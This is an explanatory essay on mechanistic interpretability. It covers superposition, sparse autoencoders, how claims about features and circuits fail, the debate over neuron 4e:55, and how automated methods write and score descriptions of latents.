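# Proposing and testing features and circuits in neural networks, and measuring how often the proposals are wrong

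## What a feature or circuit claim says, and the ways it can be wrong

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Developers choose a network's structure, but training sets its weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. Nobody writes the resulting procedure, so researchers have to work it out afterwards by proposing candidate features and circuits. A candidate feature is a claim that some internal part of the network detects a certain property of the input. A candidate circuit is a claim that a set of parts together carries out a behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and checking the hypothesis. It adds that confusing hypotheses with conclusions "has regrettably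 been commonplace" in the field.

### Inside a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads this list, computes something from it and adds the result back. Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's list separately. The MLP consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to it, such as ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

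A network's activations are the values inside it on a given input. A layer with 512 neurons has 512 activations per token, which we can picture as a point in a space with 512 axes, one for each neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons.

### Why one neuron may respond to several things

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

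A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks do this on artificial data when the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours stored in two neurons. Red is at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2), so their directions are at equal angles. Multiplying the activations by red's coordinates, adding the results and applying ReLU gives a reading for red. Red alone gives 1, and green alone gives −1/2, which ReLU turns into 0. When red and green appear together, each reads 1/2 instead of 1, and when all three colours appear, the activations cancel to 0. These errors are rare if colours seldom appear together.

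The second neuron is positive for green and negative for blue, so a researcher who studied it alone would find that it responds to two unrelated colours. This is why some researchers treat each sign of a neuron, or "pole", as a separate thing to explain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that the architecture fixes the axes and training determines the feature directions, which need not align with the axes.

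The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation, from superposition, which is a proposed cause of it. Bricken and colleagues give an example of polysemanticity without superposition. Suppose a network has one neuron that is either on or off, and four kinds of input, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network gets A right and guesses among three options the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on A and B, the network always guesses between two options, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that fires on both.

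The observer may also have missed what the activating inputs have in common. An image model's neuron that fires on cat faces and on the fronts of cars was for years the standard example of polysemanticity. In an October 2026 essay, quoted at length in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argues that the neuron simply detects V shapes.

### Sparse autoencoders, units and circuits

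If features are directions rather than neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. The commonest is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the decoder approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + fₙ(x) dₙ

where each dᵢ is a direction, each fᵢ(x) is the strength of that direction on this input, and b is a constant. The encoder computes the strengths:

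fᵢ(x) = ReLU( Wₑ (x − b) + bₑ )ᵢ

Training chooses the matrix Wₑ, the offsets b and bₑ, and the directions to minimise the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty drives most strengths to zero. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors. The dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 entries.

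Neither equation has a term for meaning, and training doesn't depend on what the network does with the activations. An entry might therefore reflect a regularity in the text that the network doesn't use, so claims about the entry still need support. Entries are usually called latents because, as Sharkey and colleagues note, "feature" already has too many uses.

A feature claim can be about a neuron, only its positive or only its negative activations, a direction, or a latent. "Unit" covers all of these, and "feature" is best kept for the property that the unit supposedly represents. It is still unclear which kind of unit works best. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE latents.

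A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes circuit analysis as finding sparse subgraphs of a model that correspond to specific behaviours. Researchers who propose a circuit usually state which parts belong to it and what each part does.

### One candidate, four strengths of claim

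Suppose someone finds a unit whose strongest activations are all on French sentences and claims that the unit detects French text. This claim can mean at least four things.

**It fires on French.** This is a weak claim about sensitivity, meaning that the unit is usually on when the text is French. If one token in a thousand is French, and the unit fires on every French token and on 1% of the others, then in 100,000 tokens it fires on 100 French tokens and about 1,000 others. The claim is true, but only about one firing in eleven is on French.

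**It fires only on French.** This is a claim about specificity, and it takes far more checking. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports a French neuron, found with simple classifiers that predicted a passage's language from activations averaged over the passage. The neuron looks about as clean as such neurons get, but it also fires on French names in text that is not French. Whether that is an error depends on what counts as French, which the researchers call a thorny question. They also warn that any random sample would probably miss a sufficiently rare second trigger. Bricken and colleagues could more easily check a latent that responds to Arabic script, because Unicode defines the script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. The second share ranged from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where its activation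 was above 5, so even here a claim that it fires "only" on Arabic script needs an activation threshold.

A unit can track French perfectly even if nothing later in the network depends on it, so the claim that the network uses the unit on French text needs its own test. The standard test is ablation, which means replacing the unit's value with zero or an average and measuring how the output changes. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports that zeroing a single neuron that tracks French raised prediction error on French sequences by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion, and barely raised it on other text. Both results support the claim that the network uses the neuron, although the first effect is forty times as large as the second.

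A claim that uses the word "because" needs still more evidence. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions prefaced by a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. This raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. Eftekharizadeh then looked for an internal direction that carried the endorsed option into the model's later explanation of its answer. In the most promising case, intervening on the direction had a clear effect, larger than that of a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of it did not depend on which option the expert had named. The same problem could affect a claim about a French unit whose removal damages French text, because disturbing a network changes many things.

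**The unit plays a specific role in a specific computation.** For example, the unit might register that the text is French, and later neurons might combine this with the first half of a word to predict a French ending. A claim like this must be right about the route as well as the effect. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) studied neurons that respond to German text in a 70-million-parameter model. It measured a neuron's direct effect by ablating it while holding every later component at its normal values, and its indirect effect by leaving the neuron alone and giving the later components the values they take when it is ablated. If later neurons use the German signal to make the prediction, the damage should appear in the indirect measurement. The strictest requirement for such a claim is causal abstraction. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) roughly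 defines it, a high-level description is correct if changing something in the description has the same consequences as changing the corresponding part of the network.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a ladder from causal inference that fits these distinctions. Its rungs are association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on the next. A description that predicts when a unit fires on new text is evidence of association, even if it is worded causally. The word "detects", for example, sounds causal, but claims that use it often rest on a list of examples.

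Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten prominent papers and judged that five offered a validation score as causal support without saying what would have to be true for the score to show causation. They judged that three more did so in part. Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand and only one person coded them, so the audit gives examples of the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

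### Six kinds of error

Each addition to the claim opens a new way to be wrong. For the French unit they look like this:

| Kind of error | What it would mean for "this unit detects French text" |
|---|---|
| Too broad | The unit fires only on French verbs |
| Too narrow | The unit fires on French, Spanish and Italian alike |
| Correlated but unused | The unit tracks French, and nothing later depends on it |
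| Right parts, wrong role | The unit matters on French text, but its job is to suppress English words |
| One of several equally good accounts | Another description, or another unit, passes every test equally well |
| True only on the data examined | The claim holds on parliamentary transcripts and fails on web pages |

A description of a unit is too narrow if the unit also responds to things the description leaves out, and too broad if it covers things the unit doesn't respond to. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives an example of each. One neuron, found by searching for passive verbs, fired on all of them but also on neighbouring prepositions and some other participles, so "passive verbs" was too narrow. Another, found by searching for verbs, fired on most verbs but not on passive ones, so "verbs" was too broad. Both neurons respond to categories that English grammar has no handy name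 for, so any short label will be slightly too broad or too narrow.

Errors that depend on the data are harder to spot, because a claim can fit the text it was tested on very well and still fail on other text. The same researchers searched for neurons that respond to 21 two-word phrases such as "social security" and found many that seemed almost perfect. Over a wider body of text, these neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. In another test, a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers scored above 0.95 on a standard accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare in the comparison set to lower the score much.

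Even careful experiments can leave several equally good explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found "emotional" responses in a dead fish, distinguishes two reasons for this. Sometimes the evidence is too thin to choose between descriptions, as when "French" and "text full of French function words" predict the same firings. The remedy is to limit the kinds of explanation allowed. Sometimes the network really does contain several routes, each enough to produce the behaviour by itself, and the remedy is to intervene in more targeted ways.

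Redundant routes can also make the two usual tests of a part's importance disagree. A part is necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs with only that part active. A part with a backup can be sufficient without being necessary, so ablating it changes little and a true claim about its role looks false.

### Why there is no single error rate

We can't say how often candidates are wrong until we specify which errors count, which candidates are included, and who or what judges them. The claim that the French neuron fires on French is correct. The claim that it fires only on French is wrong if the judge counts French names as an exception, and right otherwise. The claim that the network uses the neuron is well supported in the small model, but its truth in the large one depends on whether a 0.2% effect is enough.

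The choice of which latents to examine also matters. Bricken and colleagues say they chose the Arabic-script latent, and the others they examined in detail, because such features are easy to check. Success on these latents shows that good ones exist, but it is little evidence about the typical latent among the 4,096.

The share of a network's neurons that count as interpretable depends on the tools and the criterion used. In 2023 Cammarata's team at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short descriptions of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Only 1.7% had a description that captured more than half the variation in the neuron's activity. Cammarata has since re-examined the same model with newer AI tools and, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The tools had improved, and having one main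 meaning is an easier criterion to meet than having a short description that predicts the neuron's activity. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* that Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

Both figures measure how many neurons a method could describe, not its error rate, which is the share of accepted candidates that turn out wrong. A method that labelled 1.7% of neurons and got every label right would have an error rate of zero.

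## Proposing a feature by looking at what activates a unit

A researcher can propose a feature by starting from a property and searching for a unit that tracks it, which is how the French neuron was found. Starting from a unit and looking at what activates it requires no list of properties in advance, so it can reveal properties that nobody thought to search for.

The researcher picks a unit, runs the network on a large collection of texts or images, and records the unit's activation on each one. They look at the inputs with the strongest activations, usually along with a sample of weaker ones, and ask what these inputs have in common. In a language model they also check which output words the unit makes more likely. Then they write down a guess, such as "fires on French text". A poor choice at any step can lead to a convincing but wrong guess.

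### Choosing the unit

Neurons are part of the network, so everyone who studies the same network finds the same neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues for studying them directly instead of first decomposing the network with a second model. The units of such a second model, called latents, are attractive because the inputs that activate a polysemantic neuron most may share no single pattern.

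But a latent depends on the SAE as well as on the network, and some latents are artefacts of the SAE. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained several SAEs on the same activations from different random starting values. They counted a latent as matched if another run had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction). In GPT-2, about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents had no match in another run. They then ranked the latents by how much the model's prediction error rose when they set each one to zero. Of the top 50, 47 had no match.

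They traced this to massive activations, which are extremely large values that appear in a few dimensions at a few token positions and stay mostly the same across texts. Because of these values, a single direction accounts for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the models' middle layers. An SAE has to reproduce that direction, and it can do so in many ways. Delisle and Tan's SAEs kept only the 64 strongest latents for each token and did not penalize strong activations.

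Suppose the large signal is (10, 0). One latent with direction (1, 0) can reproduce it at strength 10. Two latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) can also reproduce it, each at strength 6.25, because their second coordinates cancel. So can (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at about 8.3. Different training runs produce different sets. If we set one latent of a pair to zero, the other's second coordinate no longer cancels, which disturbs the network. The latent then looks important even though the network has no separate feature that corresponds to it. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent that lay outside the dominant direction, and this reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage from setting the latent to zero.

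The pair in the example needs a total strength of 12.5, against 10 for the single latent, so a penalty on total strength should favour the single latent. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty in GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards also raised the share, to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. In two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction is weaker, the share was 87% and 92% without any fix.

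How much this matters depends on how the researcher picks latents. The artefacts are only about 1% of the latents that ever fire, so a random sample will contain few of them, but they may make up most of the top of an importance ranking, where people often start when tracing circuits. Looking at examples might not reveal the problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, 62 of these latents fire almost exclusively on the marker that opens a text, so "fires at the start of a text" would describe each one accurately, yet only 3% of them recur in another run.

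A good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a good dictionary either. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations, but nearly all of that variance lay along the dominant direction. If that direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported unexplained share. Here the factor was about 890, so the SAEs left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. The fixes also don't make latents stable in general. With the dominant direction removed, between 44% and 68% of the latents in each dictionary recurred in another run.

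### Choosing the texts or images

To find what activates a unit, researchers usually use data that resembles the network's training data, since the units formed in response to the training data. Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each of many units, lists the dataset used for each one. One latent's page names OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, split into passages of 128 tokens. Passages that short can't show whether a unit responds to something mentioned 500 tokens earlier.

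Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the pattern a neuron seems to respond to can depend heavily on the dataset used to find it. They ran sentences from four datasets through BERT, a language model Google released in 2018: Quora questions, a question-answering dataset, Wikipedia and a collection of books. Within one dataset, the sentences that activated a given neuron most often had an obvious theme, and someone with only that dataset could have labelled the neuron confidently. In another dataset, the same neuron's top sentences often had a different theme. The effect also appeared for directions that combine many neurons.

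Part of their explanation is that each dataset covers only a small part of English. The other part is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be close to one another and therefore to share a theme. This can happen even if the network doesn't use that direction. They recommend testing a hypothesis on several datasets.

Finding different themes in different datasets shows that a theme from one dataset is weak evidence of a neuron's meaning. The neuron could still have a single meaning, because a broader property might cover all the themes.

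With image models, researchers can synthesise an image for the unit instead of searching a fixed collection. They start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the unit's activation. This can separate what excites a unit from what merely accompanies it in photographs. For example, the top photographs for a unit that detects dogs will contain a lot of grass, but a synthesised image should include grass only if grass itself raises the activation.

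*Don't Trust Your Eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that images synthesized to activate a unit can be completely misleading. The researchers gave a network a small added circuit that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that arise during synthesis. The circuit passes along the unit's normal activation for photographs, but for artificial images it passes along a signal that rises as the image becomes more like a picture the researchers chose. Synthesis therefore produces that picture, even though the unit's responses to photographs haven't changed.

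That result required deliberate tampering with the network, so we can't infer from it how often synthesised images mislead in ordinary networks. Geirhos and colleagues also compared the internal activity that synthesised images and photographs of the same class produced in an unmodified network. The activity was quite different through much of the network. A synthesised image can thus strongly excite a unit through intermediate activity that photographs seldom produce.

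### Reading the examples

The strongest activations are a sensible place to start, because a unit's effect on later layers grows with its activation and the pattern is often clearest there. But they are a small and unrepresentative sample of the unit's activations. The Arabic-script latent, for example, was a far less reliable indicator of Arabic script at low activations than at high ones.

Cammarata gives examples of what neurons respond to at weaker activations. A neuron in a language model that fires most strongly on Donald Trump responds weakly to people connected with him and to MAGA hats. Another that fires most strongly on the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages, and to steam engines and other technology of the period. These weaker responses are clearly related to the strongest ones, but a description like "fires on the Titanic" leaves them out.

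Researchers therefore often sample several activation levels, as *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) does for SAE latents in an image model. The levels can be percentiles or fractions of the strongest activation, and the choice can change the result. Suppose a neuron fires 1,000 times, with a strongest activation of 10, and 950 of the activations are below 2. The top tenth by count is 100 firings, at least half of which are weak. The top tenth by strength includes only the firings above 9, perhaps three or four. A researcher could conclude that the neuron responds to a mixture of things from the first sample, but to only one thing from the second. Cammarata says that percentiles are more common, probably because they are easier to think about, and is wary of imposing one standard on every neuron.

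The display can hide a pattern too. Some of the Titanic neuron's firings looked unrelated to ships until Cammarata noticed that the next word was often "boat". The tool had used only the text before each firing. In another case, which thezvi quotes, a neuron in a frontier model fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The mixture seemed arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them.

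So people can see a theme that isn't there, as with BERT, or miss one that is. Looking harder helps them find real themes but can also lead them to see more false ones, because a determined observer can find something in common between almost any ten examples. Some neurons may also respond to inputs that have no shared property. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected "iy", then during training grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The neuron's training history links these inputs, but a researcher who saw only the finished network would have to guess at that history.

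### Reading the effect on output words

Researchers can also check how a unit in a language model affects the prediction. They multiply the unit's direction by the matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for every token, and list the tokens whose scores rise and fall the most. This list doesn't depend on the example texts, so it gives separate evidence about the unit. If a latent fires on text about geometry and raises the score of "shape", both findings support the same interpretation.

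Neuronpedia shows such a list for a layer 8 latent whose data it gives as OpenWebText. The top entries are " shif" and " shape", both at 0.95, followed by "shapes", "Shape", "shaped" and "forms". These suggest that the latent promotes words about shape, but the list also includes "ly" and "nel". The tokens it lowers most are "Mub" (−0.81), "govtrack" and "iance", which have no obvious theme. These negative effects are almost as large as the positive ones, so the size of an effect doesn't tell us whether it is meaningful.

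Any direction, even a random one, produces a list like this, because some token always has the highest score. The calculation also skips every layer between the unit and the output. This may matter little for a unit near the end of the network, but later layers may transform most of the effect of a unit near the beginning, and its list can be pure noise even if the unit has a clear function.

### Writing the guess

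Two people or two models can look at the same examples and write different guesses. Neuronpedia has two descriptions of one latent at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote that the latent responds to proper nouns related to "Car", and GPT-4o mini wrote that it responds to the repeated mention of a specific entity, such as "Carpi". Both descriptions would predict that the latent fires when a text mentions "Carpi" for the third time, but only the first would predict that it fires when a text mentions "Carter" once.

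If two descriptions of a unit both fit a set of examples, those examples can't show which description is right, however many there are. The researcher has to look for an input where the two descriptions imply different activations. This is easier if a proposed description covers what should leave the unit inactive as well as what should activate it.

### Neuron 4e:55

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a polysemantic neuron, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It is neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues concluded that the neuron responds to these things separately, rather than to something they have in common, because the images they synthesised to activate it showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

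*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* calls polysemantic neurons a significant barrier to the original effort to work out the network's circuits.

According to the account that thezvi quotes, Cammarata opened the same grid of cat and car images six years later and wondered for a few seconds what one thing the neuron might detect. A V shape seemed the obvious answer, since a cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. Cammarata argues that the network has more than a hundred neurons of this kind, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share. The essay also suggests finding such patterns by describing the neuron without using groups of nouns.

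Several other inputs support this reading. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron fires on the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and IBTimes UK reports that it fires on V-shaped flames and fox faces. Rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times adds that it does not fire on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

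The pool table is the most informative of these examples because it is neither a cat nor a car, so the 2020 description was at least too narrow. But a large image collection will contain many V shapes, and some of those images will activate the neuron for other reasons. To judge how well "V shape" fits, we would also need to know how strongly the neuron fires on pool tables compared with cats, and how many clear V shapes don't activate it. The images in the coverage that don't activate the neuron are a start, although a snail's shell is an easy case.

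The label is also loose, which makes it harder for any image to contradict it. Hindustan Times describes the neuron as identifying pointy objects, and Cammarata calls it both a pose neuron and a V-shape neuron. These descriptions all fit a fox's face, but a V-neck jumper has a V without being a pointy object, and a needle is pointy but barely forms a V.

Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The criticism is fair for this neuron, but it also applies to the 2020 reading, because both came from looking at images and asking what they had in common. The synthesised images seemed conclusive in 2020. Work by Geirhos and colleagues gives a reason to trust such images less, though nobody has shown that they were misleading in this case.

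Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics, Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature underlying both. Cammarata thus concedes that the 2020 observation was correct. The remaining dispute is whether the network put two unrelated things into one neuron or whether both are instances of one shape.

Both readings predict that the neuron will fire on ordinary photographs of cat faces and car fronts, so more of those photographs can't distinguish between them. A researcher could instead test cats and cars without the V, using cat faces from angles at which they look round and cars from the side. If the neuron fires on these nearly as strongly as on the images that activate it most, it is detecting the objects. The researcher could also draw plain V shapes in different sizes, textures and angles. If these activate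 the neuron about as strongly as cats do, the V shape alone is enough to activate it.

To avoid picking convenient cases, the researcher could sample photographs at every activation level and ask people who can't see the activations whether each photograph shows a cat or a car, and whether it contains a V at the right angle. The better description is the one that more accurately predicts the activation on new photographs.

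The network's weights are another source of evidence. If the new reading is right, most of the neuron's input should come from earlier neurons that detect slanted edges and contours. If the input came instead from one group of neurons for eyes and whiskers and another for headlights and bonnets, the 2020 reading would be more plausible.

We can also ask what later neurons do with the signal. Cammarata does this for another example from *Zoom In* (2020), in which a car feature seems to spread across a set of dog neurons. *Zoom In* treated this as the network storing the car feature for later neurons to recover, but Cammarata now says that no later neurons use that combination. For 4e:55, we can check whether later neurons combine it with other signals to tell cats from cars, or use it as information about shape whatever the object is.

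These tests might not clearly favor either description. For example, plain V shapes might activate the neuron a third as strongly as cats do. Both "V shape" and "cats and cars" would then be incomplete, and the better description would be a V shape with a preference for certain objects.

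## Writing a description and scoring it

A sparse autoencoder can have thousands or millions of latents, so researchers can't argue over each one as they have over neuron 4e:55. They usually use language models to write and score the descriptions instead. One model, the explainer, is given some of the texts on which a unit fired and writes a description. Another, the scorer, is given only the description and some different texts, and predicts where the unit fires. The score measures how well the predictions match the unit's real activations.

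A low score can mean that the description is wrong, that the scorer is weak, or that no short sentence can describe what the unit does. A high score can also have causes unrelated to the description, so to interpret a score we need to know how each kind of test works.

### Simulation

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this loop in 2023, in the GPT-2 XL study that Cammarata took part in. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe the procedure. GPT-4 saw five excerpts of 64 tokens on which the neuron was most active, with each token's activation converted to a whole number from 0 to 10, and wrote a description. Then, working from the description alone, it predicted a number from 0 to 10 for every token in a new set of excerpts. This step is called simulation, and its score is the Pearson correlation between the real and predicted activations:

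r = Σ (aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √( Σ (aₜ − ā)² × Σ (pₜ − p̄)² )

Here aₜ is the real activation on token t, pₜ is the predicted one, ā and p̄ are their averages, and the sums run over all tokens in all the excerpts. Perfect predictions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Suppose four tokens have activations 0, 0, 10 and 0, and the simulator predicts 0, 5, 5 and 0. The score is 0.58, because the simulator predicts activation on the right token but also on the one before it. Doubling every prediction would leave the score unchanged, because correlation does not depend on scale.

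Bills and colleagues used two kinds of test set. The first had five random excerpts, but a neuron that rarely fires may not fire on any of them, and then no correlation can be calculated. The second added five of the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly. This gives steadier scores, but strong activations are far more common in the test than in ordinary text.

### Detection and fuzzing

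Simulation is slow because the scorer has to predict a number for every token. In 2024 Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI replaced it with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scorer reads a passage and says whether the unit fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the scorer reads a passage with some tokens marked and says whether those tokens fit the description. Fuzzing is a stricter test of where the unit fires. If a unit fires on the word "salt", the description "text about cooking" might do well at detection, since most passages with "salt" are about cooking, but worse at fuzzing, where the scorer has to judge the word itself.

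The usual measure for both is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active examples answered "yes" + share of silent examples answered "no")

Random guessing scores 0.5, whatever the mix of active and silent examples. Zhang and Wang put the cost of the new method at about $1,300 for 1.5 million latents, against about $200,000 for earlier methods. The combined scores from the cheaper detection and fuzzing tests had only a moderate correlation, 0.61, with the more expensive simulation scores.

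Paulo and colleagues also changed which examples they gave the explainer. Its descriptions were too narrow when they used only the examples with the strongest activations and too broad when they sampled activations uniformly, so they settled on drawing examples evenly from ten levels of activation.

Scores with the same name aren't always comparable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses a different measure for detection and fuzzing, the area under the curve, which is the probability that the scorer rates a random active example above a random silent one. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports that the same study found that settings such as the text collection and which examples were drawn changed scores more than the type of SAE did.

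### Why a balanced test flatters a description

Many tests use equal numbers of active and silent examples. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, GPT-4o mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons and then classified ten active and ten silent examples for each. Its average accuracy was 0.866, which was 43% higher than for a comparable dense network. The dense network must therefore have scored about 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

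In ordinary text, silent examples far outnumber active ones, so a description can have high balanced accuracy even when most of the predicted firings are wrong. Suppose a unit fires on 100 of 100,000 tokens. A scorer using the description correctly picks out 84 of the 100 and wrongly picks out 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 tokens. Balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.84 + 0.99), or about 0.92. But only 84 of the scorer's 1,083 predicted firings are real, so its precision is under 8%.

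In general, if the unit fires on a share π of tokens, and the scorer catches a share s of the firings and wrongly picks a share f of the silent tokens, then

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

For a rare unit, π is so small that precision depends mostly on f. If the scorer wrongly picked 0.01% of the silent tokens instead of 1%, it would make about 10 false predictions instead of 999, and precision would rise to 89%. Balanced accuracy would barely change, from 0.915 to 0.920. A test with ten silent examples can't distinguish these two rates, because even at the 1% rate, about nine in ten such tests would contain no false predictions. The same arithmetic applies to detection if we count passages instead of tokens.

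A precision of 8% is 78 times better than picking tokens at random, so the description contains information about the unit. But a precision this low is poor evidence that the unit fires *only* on the thing described, and a poor reason to use the unit as a detector.

### Scores that reward recall

Recall is the share of the unit's firings that the description predicts. Zhang and Wang report a 2024 argument by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI that simulation depends too heavily on recall and so favours broad descriptions. Their example is a latent that fires on "don't stop" and "can't stop" but is described as "stop". The description scores well because it covers every firing. It would wrongly predict a firing on a plain "stop", but a test made of the strongest excerpts and a few random ones will seldom contain one. The problem gets worse as latents become rarer and more specific.

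Drawing all the test examples at random causes the opposite problem. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would contain no activations about 90% of the time, and a scorer that always answers "no" would then get every token right. A test needs extra active examples to measure recall and many inactive ones to measure precision, so no small test measures both well.

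A description can also score higher by being longer. If a latent has five unrelated triggers, a description that lists all five can score as well as the description of a latent with one clear meaning. A high score therefore doesn't show that a unit has a single meaning. Zhang and Wang tested the effect of length by allowing the explainer 15, 30 or 60 words for 2,240 latents. Accuracy rose only from 57.3% to 60.2%. But the explainer used an average of 35 words even when it had 60, so the experiment didn't test very long lists.

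In their own test, DAME, the scorer ranks three examples by how strongly they activate the unit. They compared it with other tests on 80 artificial features, each with a correct description and a false one that swapped the triggers for strong and moderate activation. DAME gave the correct description the higher score for all 80 features, prediction of activation levels did so for 67, and the yes-or-no methods for at most 22. This is expected because the two descriptions agree on which texts activate the feature and differ only in how strongly. DAME draws its examples mainly from texts that activate the unit, so it does little to detect descriptions that wrongly predict activation on other texts.

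### Explainers that run experiments

An overly broad description is easy to expose by writing a text that fits it and checking whether the latent activates. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds this test into the explainer. GPT-5 looks at a latent's ten strongest examples on Neuronpedia and proposes four hypotheses. For each one, it writes a sentence that should activate the latent, checks the resulting activation, and then accepts, rejects or rewrites the hypothesis, or tries another sentence. It then combines the accepted hypotheses into a description, which can cover more than one trigger.

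Neuronpedia's description of one latent in Qwen3-4B covered English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the latent, and narrowed the description to "can't". For a latent in Gemma 2 2B that responds to locks in computer code, SAGE tested the ordinary meaning with "He turned the lock on the door", and the latent stayed inactive.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method, both using GPT-5, on four layers in each of three models. They measured generative accuracy by having a model write new sentences from the description alone. A sentence succeeds if it drives the latent above half its highest activation in the original ten examples. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score. Averaged over the twelve layers, SAGE scored 0.59 on generative accuracy and 0.71 on predictive accuracy, compared with 0.30 and 0.64 for Neuronpedia's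 method.

Each layer's result is based on only ten latents, so individual jumps, such as the rise from 0.12 to 0.67 in one layer of GPT-OSS-20B, are uncertain. The overall increase is more certain because generative accuracy rose in all twelve layers. Generative accuracy could also plausibly rise more than predictive accuracy because it directly penalises broad descriptions. For example, a model asked to illustrate "negative contractions" will often write "won't" and fail.

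Generative accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it can give full marks to a description that is too narrow. If a latent fires on both "can't" and "cannot", sentences generated from the description "can't" would still activate it.

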